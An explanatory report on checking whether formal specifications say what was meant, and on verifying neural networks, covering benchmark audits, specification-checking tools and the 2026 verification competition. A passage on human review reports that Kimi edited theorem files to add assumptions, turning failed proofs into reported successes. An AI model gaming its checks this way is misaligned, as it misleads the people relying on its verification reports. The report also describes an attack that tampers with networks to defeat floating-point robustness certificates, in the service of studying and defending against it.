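Lim and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck has shifted from finding proofs to deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) say much the same in *The proof is in the spec*, written for the verification company Runtime Verification, and count the choice of models and assumptions as part of the bottleneck. They discuss a run in which Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's Claude Code, asked a model to formalise a software toolkit and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus consider the bugs real and the method useful, but say that such a run does not yet establish whether the code is correct.

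The library project is good evidence for the claim. Anthropic and Theorem reused harnesses instead of writing specifications, which let them prove theorems about 123 libraries in a few weeks but also made the theorems narrow. More computing power would yield proofs for more harnesses or larger inputs, but those proofs would still not cover behavior that a harness doesn't exercise, such as reading twice from the same stream.

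In other cases, though, the specification exists and the proof is still missing. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for programs where Claude failed to find a proof. Agents wrote 29 of the verification harnesses, and people needed only light inspection to approve them, but nobody has yet proved the theorems. Better specifications took fairly little effort in that case, which made proving the bottleneck again.

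The xv6 project also needed a lot of expert work on the proof itself. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. The two researchers laid out the overall plan and were heavily involved in designing the intermediate specifications that divide the proof into manageable parts. Much like seL4's invariants, these specifications exist so that people can complete the proof, not to state what users want.

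So the claim is convincing for simple properties such as "never crashes", but less so for the properties people care about most, which remain hard to specify and prove. Mistakes in the specification are also harder to find than mistakes in the proof, because a proof checker rejects nearly every faulty proof but can't detect a missing requirement.

Keles proposes that people stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have verified. Instead of "cJSON is verified", they would say something like "when a single-threaded RISC-V program makes these particular calls to cJSON, it exits normally on every input under 64 MB". A programmer who plans to call other functions could then see that the proof does not cover them.

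## Checking that a specification says what was meant

A proof checker compares a proof with fixed rules of logic. No equivalent tool exists for specifications, because such a tool would have to compare a specification with what somebody intended. *Fidelity* is the degree to which a specification admits all the behaviours that people intended and no others.

For a program that turns an input into an output, a behaviour is an input-output pair. Let I be the set of intended behaviours, meaning those the user would accept, and S the set the specification allows. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls a specification *sound* if every behaviour it allows is intended (S ⊆ I), and *complete* if it allows every intended behaviour (I ⊆ S). An unsound specification is too weak, and an incomplete one is too strong. A faithful specification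 is both sound and complete, so S = I.

One example is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns the last position r where the number is smaller than the one before it. Positions count from 0, and the function returns −1 if no such position exists. Let D(i) mean that the number at position i is smaller than the one before it, and let L(r) mean that D(i) is false for every position i after r.

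| Formula | Sound? | Complete? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L(r) ∧ D(r) | Yes | No. It allows no answer for [1, 2, 3], which should give −1. |
| (L(r) ∧ D(r)) ∨ r = −1 | No. It allows −1 for [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], which should give 1. | Yes |
| L(r) ∧ (D(r) ∨ r = −1) | Yes | Yes |

The last two formulas differ only in their brackets. When Dai and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen3.6-Flash, for this specification 30 times, it made the mistake in the second formula 8 times and gave a correct formula only 5 times. A program that doesn't check position 1 returns −1 for [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], and a verifier using the second formula would still approve the program.

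No algorithm can decide whether a specification is sound or complete when only the user knows I. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one user might expect [1, 2, 3, 4] and another [1, 3, 4]. An algorithm that receives only this sentence and a formula has to give both users the same verdict, so it is wrong for at least one of them if the formula matches either intention. More computing power would not help, because the algorithm lacks the necessary information. (Lahiri uses "sound" and "complete" the other way round.)

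### The CLEVER audit

CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 small programming problems. Each has an English description and a human-written reference specification in Lean. An AI system has to write its own specification from the English, prove it equivalent to the reference, write a program, and prove that the program meets the reference. In the original evaluation, no system completed more than one problem.

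In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three newer AI systems, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, on CLEVER. A system that reported an error as making a proof impossible had to support this with an argument or a counterexample. The audit classified 80 of the 161 reference specifications as wrong. The CLEVER team reviewed each finding and accepted them all.

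The verdicts came from Claude's runs, but runs of GPT-5.4 or Kimi also attributed the error to the benchmark in 77 of 81 cases. The 81 include one more problem, which has a faulty helper function. The table gives the most common kinds of error and a few others.

| Kind of error | Specifications | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong meaning | 21 | A specification for encrypting a text describes decrypting it. |
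| "And" in place of "if … then" | 15 | "p is positive and the result is …" rules out every result when p is 0. |
| Missing brackets | 12 | A program that should swap upper and lower case can return its input unchanged. |
| Missing constraint | 8 | A program can drop repeated items from a list. |
| Lean's whole-number arithmetic | 4 | A score that should be negative becomes 0, because Lean's natural numbers stop there. |

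In 48 of the 80 specifications, at least one error came from a pitfall in Lean's notation. The people who wrote these probably understood the problem but failed to express it correctly in Lean.

Attempts to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the faulty reference specifications. For 34 of the others, Claude wrote a program and proved that it met the faulty specification.

In 13 further problems, both the reference and a different reading of the English were defensible. One reference lets a program return the selected items in any order, while the AI-written specifications require the original order. Another problem asks for a root of a polynomial. Its reference accepts an approximate root, but the AI systems required an exact one because the description never mentions approximation. An exact answer is sometimes impossible because CLEVER requires a fraction, and some polynomials,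 such as x³ + 2, have no root that is a fraction.

Sosso and colleagues asked Claude for every reasonable reading of a problem, but this barely helped. Among the 80 problems with sound references, the number of problems where Claude matched the reference rose from 61 to 65. Across the whole benchmark, Claude wrote at least one arguably valid specification for 159 problems but matched the reference for only 67. The figure of 159 relies on Claude's own judgement, which Sosso and colleagues inspected.

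Comparison with a reference therefore works only if somebody has already written a faithful one, and most software has no reference. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) mentions another benchmark with errors like CLEVER's. Its makers checked it by hand and judged roughly one specification in ten too weak and another one in six a poor translation of the task.

### Running the specification on examples

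When no reference is available, the most direct way to check a specification is to try it on examples with known answers. A function's specification usually has a *precondition*, which defines the valid inputs, and a *postcondition*, which defines the correct outputs for those inputs. Each needs examples it should accept and examples it should reject.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The official tests supply valid inputs and correct outputs. Most of the invalid inputs and wrong outputs come from "hacks", which are inputs that contestants write to break a rival's program. To run these examples, Agarwal and colleagues extended a tool that compiles a specification into a program that returns true or false.

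A program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list illustrates the method. In [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], the first 20 is at position 1, counting from 0. A postcondition that only requires a 20 at the chosen position also accepts position 3. A precondition that requires each number to be larger than the one before it rejects this list, although it is a valid input.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. GPT-5.3 Codex managed 57.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 51.1%, and three open-weight models between 21.5% and 25.5%. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the success rates are probably out of date, but other results from the study are likely to last longer:

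- If Agarwal and colleagues had used only examples that a specification should accept, GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 76.6%. Many of its specifications accepted correct behaviour but also let wrong behaviour through.
- GPT-5.3 Codex could often program a task that it had specified wrongly. In a sample of 187 such problems, it wrote a working Python program for 153.
- When GPT-5.3 Codex acted as a judge of its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong. A different model might have been a stricter judge, but the result is a warning against letting a model approve its own work.

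As with any testing, an untested input may still reveal a fault. The method also requires someone to decide beforehand which outputs are correct. Codeforces has done this for its contest problems, but the developers of a new product often haven't.

### Translating the specification back

Another method is to use an AI model to check whether a specification matches the English requirement. But reading the requirement first can bias the model's interpretation of the formula. Given "remove the first element", for example, it may fail to flag a formula that removes the last one.

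Amster and colleagues' tool, claimcheck, uses two models. The first translates the specification into English without access to the requirement, and the second compares this translation with the requirement. In one example, the requirement is to remove the front element of an array, but the specification keeps everything from position 0 up to the second-last element. The first model translates this as "all elements except the last one", and the second detects the mismatch.

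The evaluation of claimcheck used 3,234 pairs of requirements and specifications in four formal languages. The score averages the percentage of faithful specifications accepted and the percentage of faulty ones flagged. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw both texts and answered directly, it scored between 79.6 and 84.0, depending on the language. With claimcheck, it scored between 87.9 and 93.1. About half of the improvement came from better instructions, since the model scored only 4.2 to 6.0 points lower than with claimcheck when it answered directly but received the same advice on harmless rewrites and typical errors.

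When the translator could see the requirement, the share of faulty specifications that the tool caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points.

Most of the gain, however, came from accepting faithful specifications more often. For Lean, claimcheck caught 88.4% of the faulty specifications, while the direct question with the same advice caught 95.9%. Where safety is at stake, a missed fault usually does more harm than a false alarm, so the higher average could be misleading. The strongest judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, gained almost nothing over the direct question with advice, although it also saw the formula in that test. Most of the faults came from mechanical edits, such as negating a theorem, and real misunderstandings may be harder to spot.

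The translation may still be worth having when it doesn't improve the AI's verdict, because a client who can't read Lean can read it.

### Writing the specification twice

If two people independently write equivalent specifications, both are more likely to be right. Samples from a single AI model are less independent. In the example of the last smaller number, the most common answer was wrong, so a vote would have selected it.

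Dai and colleagues try to make a model's errors less alike by having it write in two different languages, which they call *contrapuntal languages*. The method has four steps:

1. The model writes ten draft specifications in ordinary logic.
2. A program cuts the drafts into fragments, which become the vocabulary of two small languages. The cuts are different in each language. For "if p then q", one language might have a single building block "if p then …", while the other has separate blocks for "if … then …", p and q.
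3. The model writes ten specifications in each language.
4. The method accepts a specification only if a solver proves it equivalent to one in the other language.

Both languages can express every draft, but the model can't reuse the structure of a formula from one language in the other.

Dai and colleagues tested the method on HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks, and LiveCodeBench, a set of harder ones. The figures below are for Qwen3.6-Flash in its reasoning mode, except for coverage, which combines three model settings. Dai and colleagues judged correctness by running examples, so some specifications they counted as correct may have undetected faults.

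| Measure | Benchmark | Voting | Contrapuntal languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted specifications judged correct | HumanEval+ | 70% | 81% |
| Accepted specifications judged correct | LiveCodeBench | 61% | 69% |
| Tasks with any accepted specification | HumanEval+ | 73% | 30% |
| Tasks with any accepted specification | LiveCodeBench | 49% | 9% |

The method gives no answer for most tasks, which is often better than accepting a wrong specification because someone can examine the unresolved cases. But nearly a third of the specifications it accepted on the harder tasks were wrong. Using two languages made the model's errors only partly independent. On HumanEval+, when two specifications were both wrong, they had the same wrong meaning 21.9% of the time across languages and 25.2% within one language. On LiveCodeBench, the rates were 5.7% and 10.1%.

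Disagreement between specifications can also be useful, because it can show a developer what to ask the user. One task is to check whether a word, or any rotation of its letters, occurs inside another word, but the task description doesn't cover an empty search word. For that case, eight of the model's ten specifications in one language gave the answer "no", while all ten in the other language gave "yes".

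### Tests for vacuity and for faulty programs

Some faults in a specification can be found without knowing much about what was intended. If no input satisfies the precondition, or every output satisfies the postcondition, the specification is almost certainly wrong, and a solver can often detect either case.

Tests can miss faults in a specification if they cover only part of it. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu et al., 2026) describes a specification whose postcondition accepted all the correct outputs in a test set and rejected all the wrong ones, but whose precondition accepted none of the inputs that the program was supposed to handle. A program could therefore do anything on those inputs and still satisfy the specification. Nair and colleagues constructed this example deliberately, so it shows that such a fault is possible but not how often models make it.

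CLEVER's equivalence test had a similar gap. For two specifications P and Q, it requires a proof that

for every program f: (f meets P on every input) ↔ (f meets Q on every input)

If no program can meet specification P and none can meet specification Q, both sides of the equivalence are always false, so the equivalence is true however different P and Q are. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications input by input, or requiring a program that demonstrably meets each one.

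*Mutation* tests whether a specification is too weak. A tester introduces a bug into a correct program, or alters a correct output, and checks that the specification rejects the result. Google DeepMind did something similar when it restored two old bugs in Signal's code. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and forbade repeats. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but automated tests with altered outputs showed it was too weak, because an empty result always satisfies it. The correct version requires an element to be in the result exactly when it is in both lists.

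Dai and colleagues used mutation to compare methods. Among the accepted specifications that also allowed the correct outputs, those from contrapuntal languages rejected 98.6% of faulty programs on HumanEval+, compared with 92.8% for the best alternative method. On LiveCodeBench, the figures were 96.2% and 78.3%. These percentages depend on which bugs the mutations introduced.

### Formalising part of the intention

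Lahiri argues that only the user can settle what a program should do, so tools should ask the user about the points where a misunderstanding is most likely, without first formalising the whole intention. The result may be a few tests, much like the fuzzing harnesses for open-source libraries. Where reliability matters more, developers can add checks that run with the program, or write a full specification for a verifier. The most complete specifications are written in specialised languages, and a tool can generate the program from them. Lahiri's colleagues have used one of these languages to produce verified parsers for 20 network formats.

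TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, generates several candidate programs from a request, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user whether a possible output is correct. For the request "find the shared elements from two lists", it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user answers "no", TiCoder discards the programs that produce repeats. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder.

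Judging one example takes far less expertise than reading a formula with quantifiers, so it is a good use of a person's time. However, TiCoder asks only about examples on which the candidate programs differ. If they all reflect the same misunderstanding, TiCoder won't ask about it, and the evidence on shared errors suggests this will happen fairly often. Lahiri also acknowledges that generating enough candidates takes a lot of computation for large programs. The study was small and used benchmark problems, so it is weak evidence about large systems.

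### Approval and what human review adds

Even a full specification that a person has approved may not say what was meant. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026), which presents a framework for using AI in safety-critical engineering, describes approval of a specification as "a recorded act, not a proof of its fidelity". Approval establishes who accepted which version and gives later checks a fixed target. The same is true of a company's approval of a set of rules for an AI agent.

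People also tend to trust automated systems too much. Tan cites research showing that this bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training alone doesn't prevent it. In another study, AI explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. A reviewer who starts with the AI's account of its own specification is much like a translator who has already seen the requirement. Reviewers would probably do better to write down a few expected behaviours first. Tan also cites a study of more than 350 language models that found their errors to be substantially correlated, so adding more AI reviewers is a poor substitute for a person.

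*AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides a rare measurement of what human review adds. The paper's AI system wrote specifications and programs for 3,037 problems from LeetCode, a site for practising programming. Each postcondition had two versions, one that describes the correct answer and one that a computer can run on examples. All the problems had passed tests and satisfied AI judges.

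| Further check | Problems checked | Problems with errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempt to prove the two versions equivalent | 3,037 | 31 (1%) |
| Expert review of the specification and program | 300 | 21 (7%) |
| Attempt to prove the program correct | 300 | 1 more |

In nine cases the experts found the same misunderstanding in both versions. A proof of equivalence can't expose this, because the two versions agree. But the experts missed one error that a proof attempt then exposed. If the 2,737 problems they didn't review have errors at the rate the experts found, about 190 of them would contain errors.

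When an AI drafts both the specification and the proof, people can largely leave the proof to the checker and concentrate on the specification. They can contribute knowledge of the intent that automated methods lack. But they don't read formulas reliably. People wrote CLEVER's reference specifications, and half were wrong. Human review is therefore probably most useful when people judge concrete examples, plain-language translations and points where two drafts differ.

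The AI must also prove the same specification that the person approved, since it could otherwise make a difficult proof easier by changing the specification after the review. In early runs of the CLEVER audit, Kimi often edited parts of the file it was supposed to leave alone, for instance by adding an assumption to the theorem. Some of these edits turned failed attempts into reported successes, so Sosso and colleagues added a check that restored the original text. Wang and colleagues locked each accepted part of a specification so that later repairs couldn't weaken it.

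The LeetCode problems were short and self-contained. For Signal, people may have had to review about 30,000 lines, and experts would probably miss more errors in a text that long.

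## Specifying and verifying a neural network

People often got the specifications of short programming problems wrong, but someone could identify and correct the errors. For many neural networks, nobody knows what a correct specification would look like.

A *neural network* is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters until the function gives good answers on a large set of examples. Engineers train networks to find pedestrians in camera images because nobody can write a formula for "contains a pedestrian". *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) points out that the requirement "Always detect pedestrians" is about people, while the network's input is a grid of raw pixels. Labelled photographs give the right answer only for those photographs, but a specification has to cover every image the camera could produce.

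*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes this as one of several challenges. For a self-driving car, the system and its environment are also hard to model.

Engineers usually deal with an uncertain environment by using a model that allows everything the real environment might do, and more. In city traffic this causes too many false alarms. If other cars may do anything, one of them can always swerve into the self-driving car, so no controller passes verification. It may not even be possible to list all the variables that matter. The system may also keep learning, and a proof about a network covers only one set of parameters, so further training requires a new proof. Seshia and colleagues also wanted faster verification tools and training methods that build in the desired properties from the start.

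Their answer to the missing formula is to specify the whole car instead of the network. "Keep a minimum distance from every object while moving" says nothing about images. But a proof of it still needs an assumption that connects objects to the network's output, such as

□ (object_ahead → detected)

This assumption plays the same role as the Warsaw assumption that a plane on the ground closes both switches. Engineers could have checked that one against the physics of landing gear, but this one is about the network, and checking it for all images again requires defining an object in terms of pixels. Seshia and colleagues suggest monitoring the assumptions while the car drives. That could work for a failed sensor or an unusually fast vehicle nearby, but the car has no direct way to tell that it has failed to detect a pedestrian.

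### What researchers specify instead

Most properties that researchers prove about networks have a simple form: if the input lies in one set, the output lies in another. The most common is *local robustness*, which means that small changes to a particular input do not change the network's answer. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest one. If class(x) is the class it picks for input x, the network is locally robust at x with radius ε when

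for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, class(x′) = class(x)

The expression ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two inputs. Some researchers measure it as the largest change to any single value. With ε = 1/255, each colour value in an ordinary digital image may go up or down by one step. Others use Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The property can be specified without defining a pedestrian, and it matters because attackers can often make a network misclassify an image with changes too slight for a person to notice.

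Some networks have inputs with a clear physical meaning, so more informative properties can be specified for them. The standard example is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Its designers had computed a huge table of scores for possible manoeuvres, and researchers trained 45 small networks to approximate the table in far less memory. Each network has 300 neurons and covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

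Sheikhi and Bak list five inputs: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), two angles, and the speeds v_own and v_int of the two aircraft. The outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict ("do nothing") and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

Genin, Papusha and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, put one of the properties into words: if the intruder is distant and much slower, do not alert. Guy Katz and others tested such properties with a solver they described in *Reluplex* (2017). The formula for a distant, slow intruder is

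ρ ≥ 55,947.691 ∧ v_own ≥ 1,145 ∧ v_int ≤ 60 ⇒ score(clear of conflict) ≤ 1,500

with distance in feet and speeds in feet per second. The intruder is at least 17 km away and moving at about a twentieth of the aircraft's own speed. The formula is weaker than the words. A network that scores "clear of conflict" at 1,400 and "weak left" at 1,300 satisfies it, and the aircraft still turns left.

These properties also concern one advisory at a time, while avoiding a collision takes a series of them. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) examined whole encounters in which the networks controlled an aircraft and found unsafe cases.

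### Robust but wrong

A network that classifies every image as "no pedestrian" is locally robust at every image, for any ε. Local robustness requires only that the network classify nearby images the same way, so proving it does not show that the classifications are correct. Researchers therefore often count the test images that a network classifies both robustly and correctly. This requires a human label for each image, and the result applies only to inputs within ε of those images.

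The right answer can also change within the radius. Suppose a distant pedestrian covers four pixels of a black-and-white image, and each of these pixels is 0.1 darker than the road on a scale from 0 to 1. Painting over the pedestrian moves the image by a Euclidean distance of

√(4 × 0.1²) = 0.2

A network that is robust at this image with ε = 0.3 must give the same answer with and without the pedestrian, so one of the two answers is wrong. Robustness is a faulty requirement here, because a network that answered correctly both times would fail it.

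No useful network can be robust everywhere. A series of tiny changes can turn any image into any other, so if no tiny change ever altered the network's answer, every image would get the same answer. Researchers therefore check robustness within a small radius around chosen images.

A small radius leaves out many ordinary changes, such as a slight turn of the camera, which can change many pixels by more than 1/255. One benchmark in the annual competition for verification tools covers camera movement, but some of its movements are only a hundredth of a millimetre. Another benchmark uses a second network to define the images. This *generator* draws a road scene from a requested distance to the vehicle ahead and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and the network under test must estimate a distance close to the requested one. The property states a right answer, but it covers only scenes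 that the generator can draw, and it means little if the generator draws the vehicle at the wrong distance.

### How the proofs work

To prove local robustness, a verifier shows that the predicted class's score minus each other class's score stays positive for every input within the radius. The task is therefore to find a positive lower bound on each difference. Most of the methods were developed for networks of *ReLU* neurons, where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

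Consider a network with two such neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂

Let x₁ lie between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. The aim is to prove that y ≥ 0.7.

*Interval arithmetic* carries a lowest and a highest value through each step. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and the difference x₁ − x₂ between 0.3 and 0.7. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The lowest possible y is then the lowest h₁ minus the highest h₂:

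1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6

This bound is true but too low to prove the property. It combines h₁ = 1.3, which requires x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.4, with a value of h₂ that requires x₁ = 1.1, so no single input produces both.

*Linear bound propagation* keeps track of how each value depends on the inputs. Since both neurons pass their input on unchanged,

y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂

so y is at least 0.8, which proves the property.

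The method is exact here because neither neuron's input changes sign. Now let x₁ range from 0.3 to 0.7 instead. The input to the second neuron, z = x₁ − x₂, lies between −0.3 and 0.3, so ReLU sometimes changes it. No straight line matches ReLU on both sides of zero, but the line through its two endpoints is never below it:

h₂ ≤ 0.5z + 0.15

Putting this into y gives

y ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 0.5(x₁ − x₂) − 0.15 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.15

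The right-hand side is lowest at x₁ = 0.3 and x₂ = 0.4, where it equals 0.6. The property is out of reach again.

*Branch and bound* splits the problem into cases. If z ≥ 0, then y = 2x₂, which is at least 0.8. If z ≤ 0, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.7. Every input falls into one of the two cases, so y ≥ 0.7 holds.

| Method | Lower bound on y, x₁ from 0.9 to 1.1 | Lower bound on y, x₁ from 0.3 to 0.7 |
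| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval arithmetic | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Linear bounds | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Linear bounds with branching | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| True minimum | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Reluplex, like other solvers, looks for an input that breaks the property. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, it lets a ReLU's input and output be inconsistent at first and repairs them later. In the wider example, it might start with x₁ = 0.3, x₂ = 0.4 and h₂ = 0.1, which gives y = 0.6 and seems to break the property. But z is −0.1, so h₂ has to be 0. Changing h₂ to 0 raises y to 0.7, so this is no longer a counterexample. If repairs keep failing, the solver splits the neuron into the same two cases as branch and bound.

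The number of cases limits all these methods. If n neurons can each be on either side of zero, there may be 2ⁿ combinations, so ACAS Xu's 300 neurons could in principle produce 2³⁰⁰. The general problem is NP-complete, and no known method solves every instance quickly. Good linear bounds often settle a case before the verifier has to split it further, and a graphics processor can work on many cases at once.

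Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier *sound* if every property it reports as true is true, and *complete* if it reports every true property as true. Both words have different meanings when applied to specifications. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete. Branch and bound can be both sound and complete, given unlimited time and exact arithmetic.

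### The 2026 competition

Tool developers have compared their verifiers at VNN-COMP every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports on 13 tools. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit, and a second track had six more benchmarks. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 main benchmarks and nine others (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

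The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 (94%) of the main problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its two developers built it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
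| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. When researchers first tried these problems, some took days and some never finished. The networks violated the property in 47 of the problems.

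A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGGNet16 properties let only one pixel change, which leaves few cases to examine. The vision transformers are almost 2,000 times smaller, but they use operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and the designers of their benchmark had removed the easy problems.

How a network was trained matters too. Konstantin Kaulen contributed classifiers for small colour images that had been trained to be provably robust. One of them classified 83.5% of test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove only 66.0% both correct and robust at ε = 2/255. At 8/255, a network with the same design classified 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%. Despite this training, most images had no guarantee against changes of that size, which a person would barely notice. Across six such networks, 5% of 60,000 proof attempts timed out after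 1,000 seconds.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

Eight of the 13 tools received penalties for wrong answers, a category in which Ladner and colleagues include false proofs as well as missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate had 955 penalties, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, and nnenum had 58. The winner had one, on a benchmark its own developers had designed to have hard-to-find counterexamples.

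These figures may also understate the problem. A tool that reports a counterexample has to supply it, so anyone can check it by running the network on that input, but a tool that reports a proof supplies nothing to check. Nobody knows the right answer to most problems in advance, so a false proof is detected only if another tool finds a counterexample.

Unsound verification can go largely unnoticed, as SobolBox shows. It samples inputs, searches around the most promising ones, and reports a property as true if the outputs it has found rule out a violation. Its developer calls these results unsound. SobolBox reported 204 properties as true and received only two penalties in the whole main track.

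On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the winner reported 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks, or some of its proofs may be wrong. It received ten penalties elsewhere, and the benchmark's designers warn that this benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers because they removed most problems with known counterexamples.

Neural network verifiers have no equivalent of Lean's small kernel, so anyone relying on a result has to trust the entire verifier, including its GPU code and optimisations. The competition's organisers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check, and several groups have built tools that produce such proofs.

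### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

The calculations for the two neurons used exact numbers. Computers usually run networks in *floating-point* arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. In the common 32-bit format, as Szász and colleagues illustrate,

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0

because the format can't represent 16,777,217 and rounds it to 16,777,216 before the subtraction. If the computer subtracts first, the answer is 1. A chip that adds numbers in parallel may use a different order each time, so a network's output can vary even for the same input.

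Rounding can break a property that is easy to prove for real numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of x / (|x| + 1), a function some networks contain. Over the real numbers, it always rises with x. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286, because the computer rounds the larger denominator up.

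In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a formally verified robustness checker that computed with exact fractions, to see whether such errors matter in practice. The checker uses a *Lipschitz constant* L, a limit on how fast the gap between two classes' scores can change as the input changes. It certifies an input if the gap at that input is larger than L × ε. For example, if the gap is 2, L = 5 and ε = 0.3, the gap can shrink by at most 1.5, so the predicted class stays ahead.

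The theorem behind the checker assumes that the network computes with real numbers. Murray found certified images that a 32-bit network classified differently after a change within the certified radius, but only at radii of about two millionths or less. At the radii people use, Murray found no such case for three normally trained networks.

Murray then altered the networks as an attacker might. The attack adds a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a network that recognises handwritten digits, and subtracts the effect in the next layer. Over the real numbers the two steps nearly cancel, so the checker's results hardly change. In floating point, adding a million rounds away small differences, just as the 1 is lost when added to 2²⁴. The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, down from 98.40%, and the checker certified 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24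 of those, Murray found an image that lay within the radius but was classified differently. With a similar attack on a network for colour photographs, Murray refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

Rounding therefore seems to be a minor risk at ordinary radii for users who trained the network themselves, but it is a serious one if the network comes from somebody with a reason to cheat. The remedy is to calculate how far rounding can move the outputs and require a correspondingly larger gap. Murray proved such a method correct in Rocq, although the program that applies it is unverified Python. The method lost few certificates on four of the five image networks.

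One can instead verify the code that runs the network, using tools that model floating-point arithmetic exactly. Manino and colleagues tried eight such tools on 912 small programs, from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%.

Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the property's limits by no more than a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as right. In 2026 the organisers required the input to meet its limits exactly. If the output violated the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 was allowed, the tool that reported the counterexample kept its points, but the counterexample no longer counted against tools that had reported a proof.

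### How far this reaches into language models

The competition's only language benchmark with a published description, safeNLP, involves verifying a small network that works alongside a language model. One task is to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, because EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines. The language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the small network, which has 128 hidden neurons, classifies the list. To define a property, the designers generate rewordings of a sentence, draw the smallest box that contains the lists for all the rewordings, and require the network to give the same answer everywhere in the box.

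α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these properties, proving 418 and refuting 662. But a new rewording may fall outside the box, so the specification is too weak. It is also too strong, because the box contains lists that correspond to no sentence, and a counterexample may be one of them. The proofs do not cover the language model that produces the lists.

Large language models can have thousands of times as many parameters as VGGNet16, the largest network in the competition. Methods that require less computation can handle larger networks. Murray mentions recent work that applies Lipschitz checks to models with billions of parameters, and NeuralSAT's developers are working on bounds for large GPT models.

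Robustness is also a poor requirement for text, because a tiny edit can reverse the right answer. For example, "Which of these mushrooms are safe to eat?" and "Which of these mushrooms are unsafe to eat?" differ by only two letters. People also mostly want to know whether a model's answers are true or harmful, and nobody has a formula for either.

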